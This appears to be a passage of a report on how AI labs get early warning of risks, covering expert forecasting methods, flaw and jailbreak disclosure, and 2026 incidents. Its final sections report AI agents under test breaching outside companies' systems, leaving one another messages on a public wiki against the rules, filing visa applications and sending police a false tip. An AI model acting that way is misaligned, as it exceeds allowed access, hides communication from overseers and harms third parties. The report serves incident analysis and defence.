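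Published lists of signals can add to the hype. For each of the 221 technologies, Eulaerts and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description, including what was new about it, from the abstracts of the ten most-cited papers. The descriptions are full of praise, unsurprisingly, since authors rarely undersell their work in abstracts. According to the report, one entry, Industry 5.0, is a vision of more human-centred manufacturing rather than a technology as such.

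Unpublished work is the hardest to deal with, because a search finds nothing whether the work is secret or doesn't exist. There are sometimes indirect signs. A group that wrote about a topic twice a year may stop publishing after its members join a company, or a product may do something that no paper explains. Neither proves much, since researchers also change subjects and companies often improve products without new science. But either is a good reason to ask someone who works in the field.

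Even published work may give little early warning. In multimodal AI, which combines text with images or sound, Zhou and colleagues found 29 ideas that rose in 2024, but 25 of them had papers in only one earlier year, usually 2023. Someone who checked every December would have had at most one chance to notice most of these ideas before they rose, and no earlier data to compare them with. A lab can partly make up for this by searching every week and having someone who knows the field read isolated papers, instead of waiting for more to appear.

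## Surveying experts and using their forecasts

Experts often hear of a result months before publication, and they can judge an isolated paper that a count of papers would miss. But a single expert may be mistaken or overconfident. If a lab asks many experts for numerical forecasts, it can compare their views, notice when those views change, and check later who was right. The EU Code lists both expert panels and forecasts among its methods for gathering outside information.

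### Whom to ask

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people forecast, surveys superforecasters as well as experts because knowing a subject and predicting it are different skills. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the first superforecasters were the most accurate 2% in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The institute's repeated survey on AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), includes 60 superforecasters and more than 330 experts.

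Superforecasters are more accurate on some questions, and subject experts on others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022, and scores their answers to the 38 questions with known outcomes. Overall, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. On four measures of AI progress, though, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters. In a later study of laboratory biology, the superforecasters' forecasts were closer to the results than the experts' were. A lab should therefore survey both groups if it can afford to.

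The organiser should also check which experts are missing from the sample. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Of those who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and only nine people (4%) worked at a frontier AI company. Of those who gave a region, about 79% were in North America or Europe. Self-selection can also skew the sample. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and acknowledges that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Only 87 of the 111 reached the final third of the questions.

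### Writing a question that has an answer

A resolvable forecasting question names an event, a deadline and a way to decide whether the event happened. "Will chatbots soon help poisoners?" is a reasonable worry, but it is too vague to be a useful forecasting question. Two experts who both say 30% may mean different things, and nobody can score their forecasts. A lab might instead ask, "By 30 June 2027, will anyone publish a study in which instructions hidden in an uploaded file make one of these five models answer forbidden questions in at least 20% of attempts?"

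Small differences in wording can change experts' forecasts a great deal. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss the 2023 survey published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. The median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, it was 2116. Even with a fixed definition, asking the question differently moved the answers by ten to fifteen years.

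A clear question can still fail if someone else controls what it measures. One survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion in 2025, and OpenAI then dropped the category. LEAP avoids some of this problem by asking whether most panellists will agree, at a later date, that something has happened. But the answer is then a prediction about opinions, which is easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after a reader explained an error over a question of this kind, according to comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

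### Whether experts see one another's answers

In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer questions separately and anonymously. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and the experts may then revise their answers. Most studies have two or three rounds. Anonymity lets a junior researcher disagree with a famous one. Experts can also learn facts from the summary that only one of them knew.

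The Delphi method has several variants. A real-time Delphi keeps the summary online and lets people change their answers whenever they like. A policy Delphi is meant to draw out the best case for each opposing view instead of agreement. Some organisers let the experts talk openly but collect private estimates before and after the discussion. The 2022 tournament went further by asking people with opposing views to try to persuade one another.

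Experts may move towards the middle because it is uncomfortable to be far from it. An expert who has seen the spreadsheet trick work might say 90% in the first round, find that the median is 20%, and come down to 50% without learning anything. The final report would then show a reassuring agreement. For early warning, the lab should treat the first-round answers as the main result and use later rounds to find out why people differ.

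### How often to repeat the survey

LEAP sends out new questions every month but repeats each question much less often. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments would be too slow if AI capabilities change within a few years. They recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own. A lab could repeat its most important questions every two months, and also as soon as a trigger occurs.

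AI systems can make forecasts more cheaply than people. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A lab could run such systems weekly between rounds of human forecasts. But they can't report what a toxicologist heard at a conference, and Alexander lists conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") among the remaining challenges.

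### Combining the answers and scoring them

Suppose five experts answer the question about uploaded files. The median, the middle answer, is the simplest way to combine them. Another way is to average their odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

so 20% is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, or one to four. Adding the five odds and dividing by five would let the most confident expert dominate. Forecasters usually take the geometric mean instead, which means multiplying the odds together and taking the fifth root:

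(0.053 × 0.111 × 0.25 × 1 × 9)^(1/5) ≈ 0.42

Dividing 0.42 by 1.42 turns this back into a probability of about 30%.

Once the deadline passes, the lab can score the answers with the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and the worst possible score is 1. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

| | Probability | Odds | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
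|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5% | 0.053 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Expert B | 10% | 0.111 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Expert C | 20% | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Expert D | 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert E | 90% | 9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Median | 20% | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Averaged odds | 29.6% | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

If expert E had said 99.9%, the median would still be 20%, but averaging the odds would give 52%. Averaging odds is therefore more sensitive to one expert's strong warning, but also to one expert's overconfidence.

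The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards experts for reporting what they believe. An expert who believes an event has a 20% chance can expect a score of 0.16 by reporting 20% and 0.20 by reporting zero. A score on one question is little evidence of an expert's skill, so the lab should average over dozens. The choice between median and mean can still change the conclusion. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), ten expert forecasters had a median score of 0.0225 on 157 questions, about what one gets for giving 85% to something that then happens. Their mean was 0.1573, because a few bad misses pulled it up. The paper compares the median with a score of 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3 and concludes that the experts were far better, but the experts' mean was worse than o3's score.

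Scoring can also favor experts who never warn of rare dangers. If two out of a hundred feared events happen, an expert who gives every event a 0% chance scores 0.02, which is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.052 scored by an expert who says 20% every time. A lab should use scores to weight its experts on ordinary questions, but not to drop the people who worry more than the rest.

Pooling forecasts usually improves accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but it did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Bigger pools aren't always better. Wilson found that a team of all 274 AI forecasters did much worse than the ten best.

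### How forecasts about AI have fared

Most of the recent forecasts underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. FrontierMath tests hard mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests hard programming. The evaluation group METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the system completes 80% of the time.

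| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
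| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040.

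Todd blames two mistakes for the slow forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a forecast midway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread benchmark scores, because at low scores a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Company leaders made the most accurate predictions, which were only slightly optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months. They had seen unreleased models, but they also had a commercial incentive to be optimistic.

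Todd wrote in October, when it was already possible to show that a forecast for December was too low, but not that it was too high. This biases the comparison towards finding underestimates. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for AI revenue in 2026 may turn out to be too high. Forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

A different group did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, most of whom found the survey through a newsletter and posts on X. Many were early in their careers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, they expected 88% and the actual score was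 80.9%. These results suggest that people who follow AI closely can forecast accurately a year ahead and don't always guess low. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the others.

Their misses are more worrying for a lab because they concern the abilities that early warning is meant to detect. On Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, they expected a top score of 62%, and the best model reached 82%. They also put only a 30% chance on OpenAI raising its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. A single outcome can't show that the 30% forecast was wrong, and this one depended on OpenAI's own judgement. Some forecasters had assumed that labs would be reluctant to report high scores on dangerous skills.

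### Two opposite errors about biology

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI system matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

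Most participants expected no system to do that until after 2030, more than five years away, but OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025. According to the institute, models reached the threshold in the months after the experts answered, so the forecast was out of date by the time it was published. In its abstract, the study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, describes models as having "already crossed" the threshold, which was true at publication but not when the experts answered.

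On the same test, *AIs Are Expert-Level at Many Virology Skills* reports a score of 43.8% for o3 and an average of 22.1% for individual virologists, who could use the internet. eWeek lists 33.6% for the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Beating the average virologist is easier than matching the best team, but anyone who had run the test on that model would have seen the gap closing six months before o3. The 1.5% estimate applied to a hypothetical future, but once o3 had met the condition, it became the experts' estimate for the actual world.

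Forecasters made the opposite error when asked about practical work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 forecasters about a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The control group had only internet access, and the other participants could also use mid-2025 language models.

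| Share of novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The comparison is rough because there were only 17 virologists. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* also found that novices with AI probably got further through the intermediate steps, so the trial does not show that AI was useless.

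Experts expected AI to pass a written test much later than it did, and they greatly overestimated how much it would help beginners with laboratory work. An AI lab should therefore keep separate records of forecasts about test scores and forecasts about practical effects, and correct each kind by its own past errors rather than moving every predicted date earlier.

### Why a panel can be late

A survey takes weeks to run and more weeks to publish. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed panellists between 20 April and 11 May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and published the results in June. In one question, it asked them to forecast the longest METR time horizon by the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open,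 METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

Regular updates to forecasts are hard to keep up, even for specialists. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when powerful AI will arrive, delayed its second update of the year, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), because of other publications and work on its model.

Experts who read the same papers and newsletters also tend to make the same mistakes, for the same reason that close partners repeat each other's news. If r is the average correlation between the errors of n experts, the panel is worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

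n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of 300 experts have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their forecasts are worth about as much as ten independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about two, and recruiting another 300 experts would add almost nothing. A large sample can therefore make the median forecast look precise when the experts are all wrong in the same direction.

Wording can also make a forecast seem earlier than it is. Reports that the June 2026 update gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence leave out a condition. The institute defined it as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and 2050 was the median date assuming they do. Allowing for the other 20%, the year by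 which the chance reaches 50% is nearer 2057. The answers also ranged widely, with a 25% chance by 2039 in the conditional forecast.

Finally, most panellists can't see unreleased models, so they may forecast that a result is years away when a lab has already achieved it in private tests. Murphy and colleagues found that most LEAP forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about superintelligence. This may be partly because the leaders want to impress investors and partly because they know things the panellists couldn't. A lab can reduce the problem by showing a few outside experts its unpublished results under a confidentiality agreement.

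### What panels still do well

An expert may be wrong about a date by ten years and still be right that one danger is worse than another. In the biology study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and at 0.4% if there were also safeguards against jailbreaking and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Nobody can check those numbers, but they suggest which safeguards the experts would put first, and a lab can use that information without trusting the exact figures.

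By surveying a panel, a lab can also see where experts disagree, which it couldn't learn from a single adviser. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. When the experts disagree, the lab can ask why. They may be using different definitions, or one may know of an experiment the others haven't seen.

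Conditional questions are useful because they show what would change forecasters' minds. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted AI's effects on research and society under several hypothetical test results. In a similar exercise for biology, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% succeeded without it. The median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. When the imagined success rate with AI was 50%, the estimate was 1.3%. A lab with such answers knows in advance which experiment to run and roughly how much each result would worry the experts.

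Repeating a survey can also show when evidence fails to change people's estimates. Of the 65 forecasters who replied again after learning the trial's actual result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their estimates also converged, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so either could be the cause.

Good short-term forecasters are not necessarily better at predicting distant catastrophes. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on risk by 2100. Pooled forecasts may also be less reliable on questions like these. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, across about a million questions, group forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly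 consequential areas.

### Reading a survey as a warning

A lab that reads only the median of its five experts' forecasts, 20%, may miss something expert E knows. E's forecast may be much higher because E has a weak grasp of probability, or because E watched a student use a spreadsheet to get past a model's refusals last week. The lab can find out which with one phone call. A simple rule is to contact everyone whose odds are more than five times those of the median, and to ask what they have seen, what they expect next and who else would know.

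Outlying forecasts in published surveys also deserve attention. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports low median forecasts for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, but a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. If Todd's figure of 53% for the end of 2025 refers to the same problems, that quarter was much closer than the median. Outliers are often wrong, but they are worth reading because calling a forecaster takes little time and an explanation is easy to check.

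A change in forecasts between survey rounds can be a warning even when the forecasts themselves don't look alarming. In the June 2026 update, 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question about AI's effect on society by 2040 that they had also answered nine months earlier. On a ten-point scale where credit cards rate 7 and electricity 8, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases are small, but the most common first choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

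The comparison is sound because it follows the same people. If a lab replaces a third of its panel between rounds, the average may change just because the newcomers are more worried. The lab should also check how many people moved each way. In this comparison, 15% of participants raised their forecast and 11% lowered it, in each case by more than a point. A shift like that is a reason to read the explanations, but not much more by itself. If three toxicologists who have never met all double their odds in the same month, the lab should find out why.

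### Estimating timelines for the EU Code

Under Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory of the EU Code must estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates made with other companies. The signatory must also justify the estimate and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

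The lab first defines the next tier in terms it can measure. If the tier is "enables an untrained person to make a dangerous poison", the lab might require both a written chemistry test and a supervised trial with harmless substitutes, because test scores predicted practical results so badly. It then extends the trend in its own results, since forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than this method, and asks a panel what could change the trend. The panel can judge how much expertise a poisoner needs, but only the lab knows when its next model will finish training.

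Suppose that in December 2026 the combined estimate is a 10% chance of reaching the tier by June 2027, 50% by September 2028 and 90% by the end of 2031, and that the necessary safeguards take nine months to build. A lab that aims to finish by the median date would start in December 2027 and have a 50% chance of finishing too late. If it starts immediately, it finishes in September 2027, when the chance of having reached the tier is about 18%, assuming the probability rises steadily between the first two dates. That risk is still uncomfortably high, which is a reason to prepare a cruder safeguard that takes less time.

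The assumptions behind an estimate should be specific enough to be proved wrong. "Progress continues at its present rate" is hard to disprove. If the lab instead assumes that "no model passes 60% on our chemistry test before July", it has a date to check and a reason to redo the estimate early if a model passes sooner. The lab should also keep its old estimates and score them, so that it can correct the next one if, say, models keep reaching test scores a year earlier than forecast.

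The Code lets companies make estimates together, which offers a way around the problem of unreleased models. Each lab could privately give a neutral organiser its forecast for the same tier, based on everything it has seen, and the organiser could return only the median and the range. This would be a Delphi survey whose panellists have all seen evidence that outside experts can't. A lab whose forecast was two years later than the earliest one would have good reason to reconsider it.

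## Taking in reports from outsiders

A survey covers only the questions the lab thought to ask. In the invented case, a hobbyist described the spreadsheet trick on a blog four months before the university paper appeared. If the hobbyist had also messaged the lab, it could have finished its eight-week repair before the paper came out.

Many reports from outsiders never get sent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak (a way around a model's refusals) once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Both work at AI safety research organisations, so they see the problem from the senders' side.

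### From a stranger to a decision

A hobbyist who finds a flaw first needs to know where to report it. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that even experienced researchers often don't know this. Developers tend to keep separate inboxes for different kinds of problem, and many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. A lab can avoid much of this by linking from its product to a single page that accepts every kind of report, which staff can then sort.

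Zhu and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, with help from 49 experts at 32 organisations. Its form has six required fields and an optional path of up to 30, and it shows a question only when earlier answers make it relevant. Someone filing a report doesn't have to know whether the problem counts as a "vulnerability" or an "incident".

For this trick, the lab most needs the model version, the date, the exact file and prompt, the number of attempts and successes, and the names of anyone else who knows. It should ask the hobbyist to leave out any working poison recipe. FLARE-AI similarly does not accept child sexual abuse material and directs reporters to the authorities.

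Labs and regulators should acknowledge each report within a day or two, giving a case number, a staff member's name and a date for the next reply. This takes little effort, and a hobbyist who hears nothing for three weeks may well publish the report.

An engineer then tries to reproduce the problem. This is harder than with ordinary software because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose the trick works once in 20 attempts. An engineer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing but refusals, and might close the report as a mistake. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the engineer needs 59 attempts:

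1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

The engineer should also use the hobbyist's version and settings, since the lab may have changed the model since.

If the trick works, someone with authority over the model decides whether to add a filter, repair the model or do both. The lab then tells the hobbyist what it did, or why it did nothing. The hobbyist knows the trick best and, if given a proper answer, will often test the repair for free. Finally, the two agree on who gets credit and when to publish, so that other labs can learn about the problem.

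### Who reports, and what they bring

A university group is unlikely to use the same form as a frightened employee, so a lab or regulator needs several routes.

| Route | What it brings in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User complaints | Harm and odd behaviour in ordinary use | Often vague, and mixed with complaints about everything else |
| Flaw disclosure | Detailed faults from people who went looking for them | Reporters may fear lawsuits or losing their accounts |
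| Paid bounties | Many attempts at a problem the lab has chosen | Little about problems the rules don't cover |
| Outside evaluators | Thorough tests, often with special access | The lab may limit what they can examine |
| Other companies | Effects on their own systems, or faults in similar models | They may not know whose model is involved |
| Whistleblowers | What a company knows but hasn't disclosed | The reporter risks a career |

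*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much automated monitors miss. It compares hundreds of thousands of incidents that Microsoft recorded in generative AI services such as Azure OpenAI between June 2020 and February 2024 with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. As noted earlier, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in the generative AI services. In the other services, customers and Microsoft's own engineers together reported only 13.7%.

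Immaturity probably explains part of the gap. Almost half the generative AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many relied on monitors adapted from other kinds of service. Monitors can easily count failed requests, but they can't as easily detect fluent answers that are wrong. Chen and colleagues found that users often reported such answers.

The study is about reliability more than danger. About half of the severe incidents were slow or degraded services, another 36% were failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved bad output. Many human reports had to pass between teams before reaching the right one. Generative AI incidents took about 72% longer to resolve than others, although the way they were reported is only one possible reason.

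*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues at MIT, Stanford and a dozen other institutions, sets out the best-known plan for handling flaws that outsiders go looking for. It makes three proposals, which Stanford HAI summarises in *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025). First, researchers would use a standard report form and follow good-faith rules borrowed from computer security, such as doing no harm to users and protecting their privacy. Second, companies would promise not to sue these researchers or ban their accounts, a protection known as a safe harbour. Third, a Disclosure Coordination Center would report each flaw to every developer it might affect and keep a public record of what they did about it.

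The center is the most ambitious proposal and probably the most valuable for early warning. Different labs' models often share flaws, but anyone who finds one now has to report it to each company separately. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in the forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more. FLARE-AI is meant to let people write one report for many organisations, but when it launched in July 2026 only a few had agreed to receive reports from it directly.

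Bounties pay outsiders to work on a specific problem. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to get past a new filter on questions about chemical weapons. By its count, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 conversations over about a week. Four passed all eight levels of the test, and the company paid out $55,000. This gave Anthropic a rough measure of how hard the filter was to beat, which it could not have got from a few unsolicited reports. But people who want the prize work on the set problem, so a bounty is a poor way to find a danger nobody has thought of.

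### Outside evaluators and the 30-day limit

The EU Code gives independent evaluators some of the protection that Longpre and colleagues want for everyone. Labs may not retaliate against them through lawsuits or technical means such as blocking access. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the lab's published disclosure procedure. A lab needs an exceptional reason, such as a material increase in systemic risk, to delay publication by more than 30 business days.

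The limit of thirty business days is six weeks, two weeks less than the invented lab needs for its repair. Suppose the university group reports the trick privately and publishes six weeks later. The lab then has only its crude filter for the two weeks after publication. But if criminals still start using the trick twelve weeks after the paper, the lab finishes its repair ten weeks before they start, compared with four weeks if it had first learned of the trick from the paper.

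The Code's promise covers independent external evaluators, which may not include a hobbyist with an ordinary subscription and a blog.

### Tips from companies and employees

The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about exploitable flaws, threats to their models and worrying new capabilities. It says details of how the companies use the agreement are unclear. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the agreement, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that managing these risks requires getting timely information to the right people, but outsiders can't tell how often that happens.

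A single tip can make a large difference. In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company about activity that turned out to be unauthorised use of its models by a few contractors at data-labelling firms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the access had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included one of the company's most capable models without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, so nearly all the delay was in finding out.

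Lab employees are outside sources for a regulator, though not for their own lab. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain dangers. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Monthly updates are a good rule for any reporting channel, because people who hear nothing back tend to assume their report was ignored.

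### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing (models working on their own with software tools) got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident is unusually exact about who knew what on which dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal OpenAI team sees agents leaving one another messages and using the internet against the rules |
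| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to shut down the software the agents were misusing |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | The agents operate inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes news of an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
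| 19 July | A further alarm goes off at OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face had noticed the attack and knew that an AI agent was behind it, but not whose. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the police. OpenAI had the missing information, but the companies made the connection only when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face material in their own investigation and got in touch.

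Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the delay from 11 July, which is fair to Hugging Face because it spent much of that time looking for an unknown attacker. OpenAI took only about a day to tell Hugging Face after the alarm of 19 July, but it had lost far more time in May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

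The message of 17 July is the most useful detail for outside monitoring. OpenAI read about a strange incident at another company within a day and asked whether it was itself a victim. A lab in that position should also check its own records for signs that it might have caused the incident, even before it has a particular reason to suspect this.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked for signs that its Claude models had also reached the internet from test environments meant to be sealed, and found that they had breached three companies, according to Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free*. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner over whether the test had internet access. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of outside news leading a lab to discover its own incidents, which is what monitoring is meant to achieve.

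Notification took longer in most of the other cases.

| Incident | Who told the people affected or the public | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents use a German wiki as a message board | Outside researchers | Months |
| An OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI | A month after it found out |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies during an outside lab's test | Google, when a newspaper asked | Nearly two months |
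| An Anthropic model files visa applications with the US State Department | Anthropic | About five months from the first application |
| Trajectory Labs' agents probe Epoch AI's website | Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI | Two to six weeks |

The wiki activity lasted about six weeks. Researchers uncovered it in late August and reconstructed around 18,000 posts, according to TechSpot. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about the incident for weeks.

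Volunteers then began looking for more. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) says that one group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. Much of this is unconfirmed, and in most cases the volunteers could read what the agents had posted but not tell which company was running them. This is an obstacle for the channels described above, because a teacher who finds odd messages on a class wiki can't use any lab's report form without knowing which lab is responsible.

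### Late notices and wrong addresses

Anthropic's visa case involved one application in May and 19 in August, all submitted through the State Department's public web form. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the company discovered a set of incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October. Officials had not processed any of the applications. One of Anthropic's models had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

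Nobody at the State Department seems to have recognised the applications as the work of an AI model, which isn't surprising, since a form filled in by a model may look like any other. When the harm is this slight, only the company running the model is likely to notice, so the main delay was the four months Anthropic took to do so. Anthropic then took another week or two to notify the department. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the company has since changed how it tests models.

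The White House responded by telling all AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately. Its task force said that notification "is not optional" but, as Curi and colleagues point out, didn't say what would happen to a company that didn't disclose an incident.

The Australian case shows that labs can also struggle to find the right address for a report, or not try hard enough to find it. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that OpenAI waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A first notice can be two sentences long if it says which system the model may have interacted with, on what date, and whom to call. Governments could help by publishing an address for these notices and checking it every day.

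Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, handled disclosure better than it handled the tests. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, from the research group Epoch AI, covers three events in October 2026 in which Trajectory's agents probed Epoch's site and posed as Epoch staff. The agents didn't get any private data. After Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, the agents went back to the real one twice.

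Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, notes that both organisations published accounts on the same day in November, although no law required it. Trajectory admitted that its oversight had a gap while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch AI proposed that evaluators get consent before such tests, monitor them while they run, and report fully afterwards.

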